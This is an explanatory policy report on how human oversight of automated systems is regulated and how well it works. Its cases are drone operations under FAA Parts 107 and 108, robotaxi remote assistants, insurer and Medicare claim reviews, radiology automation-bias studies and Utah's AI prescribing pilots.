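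Part 107 of the US aviation regulations covers most commercial flights by small drones. It makes one remote pilot directly responsible for each flight and gives that person final authority over it. The pilot must hold a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certificate, which requires a written test and a security check but no flying test or medical examination. Pilots must not fly if they know they have a condition that would make it unsafe, and they are subject to the same alcohol limits as airline pilots.

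Under the FAA's Part 107, the pilot or an observer must keep the drone in sight, and nobody may fly more than one drone at a time, unless the FAA grants a waiver. Each drone flown under these limits therefore has a named person watching only that drone, but it cannot deliver parcels several miles away. *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*, an analysis by the drone industry association AUVSI, argues that longer flights have depended on a patchwork of waivers and exemptions that has held the industry back.

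### The company takes the pilot's place

In August 2025, the FAA proposed a new Part 108 for drone flights beyond the operator's sight (FAA, 2025) and received over a million comments. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the final rule was still under federal review on 3 December 2026.

Under the proposal, nobody would need a pilot certificate. The company would appoint an operations supervisor. Pilot Institute's *Part 108 Explained* quotes the FAA as saying that this person is "directly responsible for and the final authority as to" the safe operation of all the company's drones. Part 107 uses almost the same words about the pilot of a single flight. A supervisor could qualify through training, experience or expertise, and would have to make sure other staff were properly trained.

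If an operation needs a flight coordinator, that person would monitor the drones and intervene if necessary. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) explains that coordinators would give high-level commands through an automated system instead of controlling the aircraft directly. For example, a coordinator might be able to order a drone to land but not steer it around a crane.

Everyone involved would have to be trained and fit for duty, according to Autonomy Global's *Introducing The FAA’s BVLOS NPRM to Unleash U.S. Drone Dominance*. Many would also need a security threat assessment, a requirement some drone companies consider excessive, FLYING reports. The FAA would decide case by case how many drones one person could oversee, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

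The FAA would examine companies more closely if their operations posed more risk. It would issue permits quickly for simpler operations, but companies with larger drones or fleets would need a certificate. The FAA's *Fact Sheet BVLOS* lists a training programme and a formal safety management system among the conditions for a certificate.

### What would be lost with the licence

The FAA would drop the licence because a pilot has much less to do when the aircraft flies itself. Another good argument for dropping it is that the company should answer for the results, since it chooses the software, the length of shifts and the number of drones per person. Only the safety driver faced charges after the Tempe crash, whereas Part 108 would put the legal duty closer to the managers who make such decisions.

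The existing licence is also weak evidence that someone can do the new job, because a written test on airspace and weather cannot show whether a person can supervise ten drones through one company's software.

DroneUp, a drone company, nevertheless "unequivocally opposes" removing the remote pilot. It argues that the new job titles are ambiguous and fall short of aviation's established standards. At the least, it wants coordinators to be trained like the ground staff who support air ambulance helicopters, who need a minimum of 80 hours of training before they start. Such training would be a better test of competence than the Part 107 certificate because it prepares people to supervise flights from a control room.

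A pilot's certificate also gives the pilot some independence from the employer. Pilots can lose it for flying drunk, and they have a personal legal reason to refuse if a manager wants an unsafe flight. A flight coordinator would have no certificate to lose, so enforcement would depend more on the company policing its own staff. This matters most for companies with permits, because the FAA would examine them less closely.

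Other commenters told the FAA that limiting people to high-level commands would remove human intervention as a safety backstop, according to DLA Piper. They are right that the limit would reduce the person's authority, but requiring a licence would not restore it. Nor would a licence address the concern of crewed-aircraft pilots that drones will fail to detect aircraft that do not broadcast their position, because a licensed coordinator several miles away could not see those aircraft either. Better detection equipment would help these pilots more than a better-qualified coordinator would.

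### Advising a car and driving it

In the robotaxi industry, a remote driver steers, brakes or accelerates a car from a distance. A remote assistant gives the car information or advice while its software keeps driving. California DMV's January draft uses this distinction to divide the state's older category of "remote operator".

How quickly the person must act depends on whether they are driving the car remotely or only assisting it. A remote driver has to watch constantly and needs a nearly instant connection. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A remote assistant can take several seconds to answer if the car can wait safely.

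Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, wrote to seven companies in February 2026 to ask how they use remote staff. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, replied that its staff can only advise. If nobody answers a request, the truck carries out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway, according to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026). Tesla, by contrast, told Markey that its staff could drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour as a last resort, but could take control only when the car was stationary or almost stationary.

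Waymo's assistants wait in a pool and answer requests from any car, rather than each watching particular cars. Some requests are as simple as checking whether a car is clean, while others involve suggesting a path around an obstacle. The software can reject a suggestion, and Waymo said in its letter to Markey that the software usually resolves the question before the person has answered.

A more senior team in the United States deals with crashes and talks to the police. It can also prompt a car stopped on a fast road to move onto the shoulder at 2 miles per hour. Waymo said in February that nobody had done this outside training.

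All the companies told Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice, but his office's report describes a case that casts doubt on this. The NTSB found that a Waymo had relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant before it passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. Software may be able to reject a path that would hit something its sensors can detect. Rejecting a wrong answer about what the sensors have detected is harder, because if the software could reliably check the answer, it would have had little need for the assistant. A remote assistant can therefore cause a dangerous mistake without steering the car.

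### Waymo's staff in the Philippines

At a Senate hearing on 4 February 2026, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, disclosed that some of its assistants work in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Waymo wrote in a letter later that month that about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of just over 3,000 cars. That is roughly one assistant for every 43 cars. About half worked in Arizona and Michigan, and the other half in two Philippine cities.

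The overseas staff must hold a Philippine driving licence, have a clean driving record, speak good English and pass drug tests. Waymo trains them in American road rules and retrains all its assistants every six months. It also gives random drug and alcohol tests to 45 percent of assistants every three months, an average of nearly two tests per person each year. That is far above the minimum for airlines. Aurora tests assistants when it hires them and afterwards only if a manager suspects a problem, although their shifts last 12 hours.

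Representative Buddy Carter, a Georgia Republican, asked the Department of Transportation to investigate foreign-based remote staff (Office of Representative Buddy Carter, 2026). Markey promised a bill to set standards for where remote staff work, what qualifications they hold and how long signals may take to reach them. His office objects that signals typically take 250 milliseconds to travel between a Waymo car and overseas staff, compared with 150 milliseconds for staff in the United States.

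The extra tenth of a second would matter for a remote driver, but it makes little difference to an assistant who needs several seconds to read and answer a question.

The objection that Philippine staff lack an American licence is more serious, because an assistant may have to interpret American signs and school bus rules. But the licensing tests in Arizona and Michigan don't cover those tasks very thoroughly. A test on the requests that cars send would be more useful, and Waymo says it certifies staff separately for each type of request. Markey's report leaves open whether the assistant in the school bus case had a US licence, so the case is not evidence against overseas staff in particular.

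Markey's strongest complaint is that all seven companies refused to disclose how often remote staff intervene. Without that figure, outsiders cannot judge whether 70 people are enough for 3,000 cars.

### California sets a time limit

California has begun to regulate how quickly remote staff respond. AB 1777, passed in 2024 and effective July 2026, requires driverless cars to have a voice link that lets emergency workers at the scene speak to a remote person. If emergency officials order cars to leave or avoid an area, the company must direct its fleet to do so within two minutes. The DMV's 2026 regulations also require companies to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds.

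The state's older regulations on driverless testing also required companies to train remote operators and to certify that the operators held the right class of licence for the vehicle. Zoox told Markey in a letter that it trains its staff to the state's standard, even though they cannot drive its robotaxis.

When a driverless car breaks a traffic law, AB 1777 lets a police officer issue a notice of noncompliance to the company rather than to a remote assistant who gave bad advice. This seems right, because the assistant saw the scene for a few seconds through a system that the company designed.

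The 30-second limit is a good kind of rule because an inspector can measure it, while a remote worker's attentiveness is hard to measure. The limit covers calls from police and firefighters, but not requests from the cars.

### How many cars can one person serve?

If each car sends a request every two hours on average and a person takes two minutes to deal with it, one person could handle 30 requests an hour, the number 60 cars would send. These rates are illustrative, since the companies keep theirs secret. If the requests came at regular intervals, none would have to wait.

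Real requests come irregularly, so some will arrive while the person is busy with another. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, requests arrive independently and vary randomly in length. The share of requests that must wait then equals the share of time the person is busy. If that share is *b*, the average wait across all requests is 2 × *b* / (1 − *b*) minutes.

| Cars per person | Requests that must wait | Average wait |
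|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10% | 13 seconds |
| 15 | 25% | 40 seconds |
| 30 | 50% | 2 minutes |
| 45 | 75% | 6 minutes |
| 54 | 90% | 18 minutes |
| 60 | Nearly all | Grows without limit |

If one person working alone had to answer 90% of requests immediately, they could serve only six cars, rather than the 60 that simple division suggests.

Far fewer requests have to wait when assistants share them. At Waymo's February ratio of 43 cars per person, 71 percent of requests would have to wait if each assistant worked alone at these rates. If 70 assistants shared all the requests from 3,000 cars, only about one request in 200 would have to wait. Waymo's real pool is less flexible because some assistants can handle only certain types of request, but its load is also lighter because not every car is on the road at once.

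The shared pool works well only while the cars need help at different times. In this example, if the rate of requests rose by just over 40 percent, they would arrive faster than the assistants could handle them. If all 3,000 cars sent a request at the same moment, the last would wait nearly an hour and a half. San Francisco had a milder version of this problem during its power cut in December 2025. Waymo said afterwards that cars at dark traffic lights had sent a surge of requests for confirmation, and that the backlog had contributed to the congestion.

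A company can prepare for this by keeping spare staff or running fewer cars. Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and will make fewer robotaxis available if necessary. A regulator could require every company to do the same, and could set a maximum waiting time that applies even during emergencies. A rule that fixed only the number of cars per staff member would be cruder, because the right number depends on how often the cars need help.

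For a remote assistant, being "present" therefore means being available within a certain time. This avoids much of the vigilance problem, since each request gives the person something definite to do. But the assistant has not seen what led up to the request, like Bainbridge's operators taking over a plant they had not been watching. Available assistants also can't help if the car doesn't send a request, which may happen when its software mistakes a closed work zone for an open road and drives in.

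A flight coordinator monitoring one drone could plausibly notice a problem that the software has missed, but a coordinator monitoring twenty will probably depend on alerts, much as Waymo's assistants depend on requests. A drone cannot pull over and wait as a car can. It can hover or look for somewhere to land, but only while its battery lasts. Before approving a high ratio of drones to people, the FAA should therefore ask companies to show what happens when several drones need help at once and nobody answers.

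## Doctors who must review what an algorithm has decided

A doctor who works for a health insurer often reviews a claim after software has already reached a decision, whereas a robotaxi's remote assistant answers when the software is unsure. Many American states require a doctor to review claims before an insurer refuses them on medical grounds, so that someone with medical training checks whether the refusal makes sense for the patient.

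### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

In 2021 Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland physician with persistent bone pain, had a blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. His insurer, Cigna, sent a letter refusing to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was not "medically necessary". A Cigna medical director, a doctor employed to review claims, had signed the letter. In 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that the same doctor had refused about 60,000 claims in one month.

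Cigna used a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", to check claims against the company's list of accepted tests and treatments for particular illnesses. If a claim didn't match, the software marked it for refusal and passed it to a medical director, who signed refusals in batches. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor recalled. Former employees said the doctors saw no patient records.

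Company documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, taking an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Cigna also sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had handled.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it was "incorrect" to say its doctors rejected claims without examining them, but declined to elaborate. It said it created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings. It added that the reviews took place after treatment, so nobody went without care because of them. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive, was unconvinced because the company had previously paid these claims. A 2014 company presentation supports him. In it, Cigna estimated that adding one nerve test to the list would lead it to refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4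 million.

Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who led the team behind PxDx, defended it on grounds of cost. A full review could cost a few hundred dollars, as much as many of the bills, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay small claims without checking them. This is a reasonable argument for refusing some small claims automatically, if patients know that software made the decision and can easily challenge it. It doesn't justify adding a doctor's signature, which gave patients the false impression that a doctor had considered their case. The medical directors had the licence and authority that the law assumes, but they could not use them because they had neither the patient's file nor the time to read it.

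Appeals corrected few of these decisions. Cigna expected only 5 percent of people to appeal a PxDx refusal. Van Terheyden lost his first appeal because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, which he could hardly have documented without a test. An independent reviewer ruled in his favour seven months after the test.

A congressional committee asked Cigna for documents in 2023. According to ProPublica, the committee's chair noted that members of Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, a private alternative to traditional Medicare, appealed about one in five refusals of advance approval and won about 80 percent of those appeals. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so probably less than 80 percent of all refusals were wrong.

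Two Cigna members, Suzanne Kisting-Leung and Ayesha Smiley, sued the company in a federal court in California in 2023. According to The Hospitalist, they argued that PxDx broke a state requirement for a "thorough, fair, and objective" review of each claim. In March 2025 the judge dismissed part of the case but found other claims plausible enough to proceed. The ruling did not settle whether a batch signature counts as a review.

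### California requires a reviewer to consider the patient

California law already allowed only licensed clinicians to refuse care on medical grounds, but a clinician who signed refusals in batches could appear to comply. In 2024 the state added rules on the software used in these decisions. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned in its analysis, *SB 1120* (2024), that AI can reinforce human bias and mask it with "the guise of mathematical neutrality".

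The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024) prohibits software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent licensed professional may make that decision, and they must do so by "reviewing and considering" the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's medical history where it applies, and the patient's individual circumstances. The law covers reviews both before and after treatment, so an insurer could not escape it by arguing, as Cigna did, that the patient had already received the care.

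The requirement to consider the patient's history is the main improvement, because nobody can do that without seeing the relevant information. But the law sets no minimum time for a review, only a maximum, which is generally five business days for a decision before or during treatment and 72 hours if the patient faces a serious and imminent threat. A short deadline protects patients from delay, but it also gives an insurer with too few reviewers a reason to rush their work.

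A fixed minimum review time would be hard to set, because a doctor may need an hour to review a request for a complicated operation but only a minute to see that a request duplicates an earlier one. A minimum would also be easy to evade, since a reviewer could leave a file open while doing something else. Still, an average of 1.2 seconds is too short for anyone to review a medical history, so regulators could use very short times as a reason to investigate.

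California law requires insurers to open their software to inspection, and the state's managed care regulator must check compliance during its periodic surveys of health plans. The regulator can fine a plan for each failure, and a wilful violation is a crime. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025), the California Department of Insurance repeats the inspection requirement for the insurers it regulates and tells them to review their tools' results periodically. Neither the law nor this guidance requires an independent doctor to re-examine a sample of refusals, which would be the most direct way to check whether the first doctor's review was sound.

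A refusal sent to a treating doctor must also include the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. This makes the reviewer easier to question, but van Terheyden's letter also named a doctor, and being named didn't make her review more thorough. The health plan pays the fines, which is more useful than naming the reviewer because the plan decides how many cases each doctor handles.

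### Medicare pays companies that refuse requests

Traditional Medicare, the federal insurance programme for people who are 65 or older or disabled, had rarely asked doctors to get approval before treatment. Tahir (2026), in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, describes how that changed for Bill Curry, a cattle farmer in Oklahoma. He had driven two and a half hours to Oklahoma City every quarter for an injection for his back pain. In February 2026 he arrived and learned that he now needed approval, so he had to return about a month later.

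Curry's injection was one of 13 services in a pilot programme called WISeR, which began in six states in January 2026. Private companies use AI to review requests for treatments that the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, considers prone to fraud or waste. CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) lets software approve a request alone but requires a clinician with relevant expertise to review every refusal, because a mistaken refusal is most likely to deprive someone of care. A mistaken approval mainly wastes Medicare's money, although it may also expose a patient to a useless procedure.

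In its *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), CMS expects companies to decide within three days, or two in urgent cases, but like California it sets no minimum time. The treating doctor must send documents showing that the patient meets Medicare's criteria, so the reviewer has at least the relevant part of the record. After a refusal, the treating doctor can resubmit the request as often as necessary and ask to discuss it with a clinician who knows the specialty.

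WISeR's rules for checking the reviewers are stronger than California's. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, the agency regularly audits whether decisions match Medicare's criteria, and reduces payments to companies that are inaccurate or late. But the companies earn a share of what Medicare saves when a request is refused. They lose that payment if a claim later succeeds on appeal, which is little deterrent if patients and doctors seldom appeal.

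The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued CMS in March 2026 for records of the programme. Documents it released in September show that a low quality score cuts a company's payment by only 5 to 10 percent. A company could make up for that by refusing more requests, although CMS can also withhold payment or remove the company from the programme.

According to the same records, two companies refused over 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. Innovaccer, the company responsible for Ohio, told CMS before the launch that its software wasn't ready and that it would approve everything automatically until it was. Automatic approval did not conflict with the rule on human review, which covers only refusals.

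*AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson) describes letters about problems that CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March. CMS told the New Jersey contractor that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days. It also questioned Virtix about blank or incomplete letters and "denial patterns that raise questions". The law firm Parker Poe (2026) notes that CMS's later corrective action against Virtix concerned lateness, not the accuracy of its AI. A backlog gives clinicians a strong reason to hurry, though lateness doesn't show that they were approving refusals without reading them.

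Figures from Texas suggest that human review there was more than a formality. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reports that about 62 percent of requests were approved at first, and 84 percent after physicians at the contractor reviewed them. If both figures describe the same requests, physicians approved 22 of every 38 that had not passed the first stage. Some of those may have succeeded because the treating doctor supplied missing documents, but reviewers who signed whatever the software proposed would not have raised the approval rate. The American Academy of Sleep Medicine (AASM) reports a comparison with Medicare Advantage, which approves 92 percent of requests nationally, but a lower rate is unsurprising in a programme that targets treatments doctors may overuse.

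WISeR has reduced how often patients receive these treatments. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, summarises a study by Neprash and Barnett of the program's first six months. Compared with other states, use of epidural steroid injections fell by about 15 percent and use of the other targeted services by about 20 percent. Use of untargeted services did not change significantly. The figures don't show how many of the forgone treatments patients needed, or how many doctors stopped requesting approval.

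The programme's future is uncertain. In July 2026 the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a resolution to repeal it, and a House committee's proposal to cut off its funding stalled. A temporary spending law has kept it running but expires on 11 December. EFF's lawsuit continues, and EFF has published the companies' contracts and CMS's guide to auditing them. These documents may eventually show how carefully clinicians review refusals, which the approval rates alone cannot show.

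### Who may read a mammogram

Diagnosing illness is more demanding than checking a request against an insurer's criteria. Mammography, the X-ray examination of the breast, has some of the most detailed American rules on who may do it. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulations under the Mammography Quality Standards Act of 1992 require a qualified "interpreting physician" to read every mammogram. Software can mark a suspicious area or score the risk of cancer, but a doctor must still interpret the images.

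That doctor needs a medical licence, either specialist certification or at least three months of formal training, and 60 hours of education in mammography, and must have read 240 examinations under supervision. To remain qualified, they must generally read 960 examinations every two years and complete 15 hours of further education every three years. The reading requirement partly addresses Bainbridge's worry about fading skill, because doctors must keep practising. However, it doesn't distinguish examinations read with AI from those read alone, so a doctor could meet it without ever practising unaided.

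The regulations set no minimum reading time, but they require clinics to follow up positive mammograms, compare them with biopsy results and review each doctor's record at least once a year. This is a better check than either insurance rule, because it compares the doctor's judgement with what was actually wrong with the patient. It works less well for missed cancers, which enter the record only if the clinic later hears about them.

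### Can the doctor check the software's reasons?

Whether the FDA regulates a program can also depend on whether a doctor can review the basis of its advice. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some programs that advise health professionals do not count as medical devices, so companies can sell them without FDA review. Among other conditions, a program must let the professional "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them. A program that analyses medical images cannot qualify, so AI for mammograms remains a device. The exemption is more relevant to software that suggests a diagnosis or treatment from a patient's written records.

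The FDA expects companies to give users a plain description of how the software works, what data it uses and where it may fail. In January 2026 the agency revised its guidance on programs that give a single recommendation rather than a list of options. It had treated these programs as devices, but now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against them if only one option is clinically appropriate and they meet the other conditions. It still counts urgency against a product, because a doctor in an emergency may not have time to review the reasons for a recommendation.

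Software can pass this test even if doctors do not check its reasons, and doctors who do check may not recognise that the reasons are bad. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 American hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with breathing failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73 percent of the time. Their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when they received predictions from a deliberately biased AI, and by 9.1 points among those who also saw which parts of the X-ray had influenced it. The difference between the two results could easily be due to chance.

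The experiment is evidence against assuming that doctors can spot a mistake just because the software shows them how it reached its answer. It does not test the exemption directly, because the FDA would regulate that software as a device for analysing images. Written reasons may also be easier to check than coloured patches on an X-ray.

### When the software is wrong

A German experiment measured how strongly wrong suggestions affect radiologists. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into the standard categories for how likely cancer is. With each mammogram, the radiologists saw a category that they believed an AI system had suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong. This table shows how often the radiologists chose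 the correct category.

| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82% | 46% |

All three groups did about equally well when the suggestion was correct, so a clinic that looked only at these ordinary cases would see no reason to prefer experienced readers. Experience helped when the suggestion was wrong, but even the most experienced readers were then right less than half the time.

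The experiment probably exaggerates how often this happens in practice. The radiologists knew that no patient depended on their answers, and real screening software should make far fewer errors. But rarer errors also give radiologists more reason to trust the software when it is wrong, just as a safety driver has little reason to expect a mistake from a car that has driven well for months.

Doctors show a similar bias when a language model gives them advice in fluent prose. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. Each doctor worked through six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. Half the doctors received correct advice in every case, while the others received advice with deliberate errors in three cases.

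The first group scored 84.9 percent on average for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. Since only half of the second group's cases contained errors, the effect on those cases was probably larger. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The training did not eliminate the bias, but it may have reduced it, which the trial could not test without an untrained group. The trial was small and used written cases, so it is better evidence that the bias exists than of how many patients it harms.

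### Colonoscopy after doctors get used to AI

Doctors may also become worse at working without the software. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Some AI systems draw a box around a possible growth as it appears on the screen. Four Polish centres introduced such a system at the end of 2021 and used it for some examinations but not others.

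Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after AI was introduced. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before and in 22.4 percent of 648 patients afterwards. The 19 doctors were experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

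This fits Bainbridge's prediction that skills fade when people stop using them, although three months is a surprisingly short time for experts to lose a skill. They may instead have formed a habit of waiting for a box to appear, which might be easier to reverse. The study was also observational, so something else may explain the fall. The centres performed about 1,380 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, up from 795 in the first, so doctors may have been more tired or hurried. They may also have examined patients with fewer adenomas.

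If AI does cause the decline, doctors could find fewer growths whenever the system is unavailable, and they would be less able to notice what it missed. Regular examinations without AI would keep doctors in practice and let a hospital track each doctor's unaided detection rate. But if AI helps doctors find more growths, some patients would receive a less thorough examination for the sake of the doctor's skill.

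None of these lapses would affect a doctor's licence, which certifies that the doctor once had the necessary knowledge and has since met any requirements for renewal. It remains valid when a detection rate falls from 28 to 22 percent, or when the doctor is reading the two-hundredth mammogram of the day. Cigna's medical directors were licensed throughout. A law that relies on a licence therefore excludes people who never had the skill to review a case, but it needs other evidence that a skilled person has paid attention to the particular case.

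### What the MASAI trial did differently

A large Swedish trial suggests that human review can work well if software helps decide where doctors spend their effort. Breast cancer screening in Sweden normally uses double reading, in which two radiologists examine every mammogram. Radiologists find cancer in only about five of every thousand women screened, so most of the mammograms they read show healthy breasts. In the MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to double reading or to screening with AI.

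The software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the software marked suspicious areas on higher-risk images. Radiologists decided whether to call each woman back for more tests.

In *The Lancet Digital Health*, Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported the cancers found at screening and the number of readings. Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported the interval cancers in *The Lancet*. These are cancers that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next appointment.

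| Result | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women called back who did not have cancer | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists using AI found 29 percent more cancers with 44 percent fewer readings. Finding more cancers is not always good, because some would never have harmed the woman. It is therefore important to also count interval cancers, which appear between screenings. If radiologists had trusted low scores too much, they would have missed cancers that the software had also missed, and many of those would have become interval cancers. The rate of interval cancers was 12 percent lower with AI. That difference could be due to chance,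 but the trial did show that screening with AI was not appreciably worse.

This is consistent with the German experiment. The radiologists in MASAI may well have followed the software when it was wrong, but it was wrong rarely enough, and helpful often enough, that women were better off overall. The trial tested the whole arrangement, so it cannot show how much of the benefit came from the software's accuracy and how much from the radiologists. It also used one software system in one country, and the results may not carry over to clinics with less experienced radiologists.

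The way MASAI selected cases probably helped. Cancers are much more common among mammograms with the highest score, so radiologists reading that group had more to find, and people notice signals better when they come more often. Using one reader for most women also saved more than 48,000 readings. The researchers did not measure how long each reading took, so the trial can't show that radiologists spent longer on difficult cases. A hospital could use the saving to give radiologists more time for those cases, or to have each radiologist read more mammograms.

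WISeR also selects cases, since software can approve the straightforward requests and leave clinicians with the possible refusals. The Texas figures suggest that clinicians can add something at that stage. But WISeR doesn't protect their time, and it pays their employers for refusals. It also has no close equivalent of the interval cancer, which reveals a mistake whether or not the patient complains. CMS could come closer by having independent doctors re-examine a random sample of refusals, including those that patients never appealed, and publishing how often they disagree with the original decision.

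## Utah's AI prescribing pilots

Utah is testing whether software can make some prescribing decisions that state law normally reserves for licensed clinicians. At first a doctor checks every decision, as an insurer's doctor is supposed to check every refusal of coverage. But Utah set out from the start how doctors could later check only a sample.

### How Utah sets a licensing rule aside

In 2024 Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and authorised it to run a regulatory sandbox, which lets a company try a product for a limited time without following every rule that normally applies. The office needs the consent of the agency that regulates the field, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. For prescriptions, that agency is the Division of Professional Licensing. Each agreement covers one company and one product and lasts up to 12 months before any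 extension. The state can end it at any time.

A company must submit a detailed proposal for outside clinicians to review, and it must let the office test the product for weaknesses. After launch, the company must send monthly data, according to the office's *Regulatory Relief Process*.

Under an agreement, the licensing division promises not to act against the company for practising without a licence, as long as the company follows the agreed procedures. The agreement does not make the software a licensed doctor. Federal law still applies, and injured patients can still sue. The office also says companies must have malpractice insurance covering the AI, or be able to pay claims themselves, before they enrol anyone.

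### Renewing nearly 200 medicines

Doctronic was the first company to use the sandbox for prescriptions. Its AI renews existing prescriptions, mostly for chronic conditions. The Utah Department of Commerce announced the pilot in January 2026 in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title.

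A patient proves their identity and photographs an old label or pill bottle. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network of prescription records, and asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent health changes. If it finds the renewal appropriate, it can authorise a supply for 30, 60 or 90 days. The patient pays $4, according to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

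The AI cannot start a new medicine or change a dose, and its list of about 190 drugs excludes controlled substances and injections. But some of the listed drugs can be dangerous. A mistake with the blood thinners apixaban or rivaroxaban, for example, could lead to a stroke or serious bleeding. The state has since removed flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeat, and butalbital, an ingredient in a headache medicine, from the list.

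The software must pass a case to a doctor if it is unusually complex, the information conflicts, or the patient may be having a complication. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point, and so can pharmacists, who can see which renewals came from the AI.

The agreement reduces doctors' review in three phases. Originally, a doctor had to approve every renewal for the first 250 patients before it went to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors would check the renewals after they were sent, and from then on they would review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month. The state later changed the first threshold so that each group of medicines needs its own 250 renewals. This was worthwhile because 250 renewals spread evenly over 190 medicines would be little more than one each.

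The office must also approve the move to the second phase. One benchmark in the agreement is how often doctors agree with the AI, but the agreement sets no minimum rate.

### How often doctors agreed with the AI

In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and reviewing doctors agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. In the other 9 percent, the first doctor asked for more information and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate in 97 percent of cases.

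The 97 percent figure is biased in the AI's favor because the second doctor saw only cases that the first had not approved, which could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. The reviewers also worked with Doctronic and were checking recommendations that the AI had already made, so automation bias may have raised even the 91 percent figure. The state has started an independent evaluation.

Reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with one another, according to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical licensing board. Because doctors also disagree with each other, disagreement with the AI does not always mean that the AI was wrong.

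Doctronic has also publicised a much higher figure, claiming that its system matches clinicians' decisions 99.2 percent of the time (Fortune, 2026). Its proposal to the state attributes this figure to a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, which are a different task from renewals. The AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2 percent of the consultations, but its leading diagnosis matched in only 81 percent.

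About three months into the pilot, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the state, according to the office's updates page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the risk in cases where doctors and the AI disagreed as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers found possible weaknesses that someone could exploit through deliberate misuse. A doctor was still authorising every renewal, so the lack of reported incidents is weak evidence of how safe the AI would be on its own.

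### Acne treatment from photographs

On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a pilot in which AI can start patients on new prescriptions for mild to moderate acne. Adults provide health information and upload photographs of their face (KSL, *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*). The subscription starts at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

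Nolla's AI can prescribe only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It must block or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne. A mistake is therefore likely to do less harm than one with a blood thinner, even though the AI does more of a doctor's job by also making the diagnosis.

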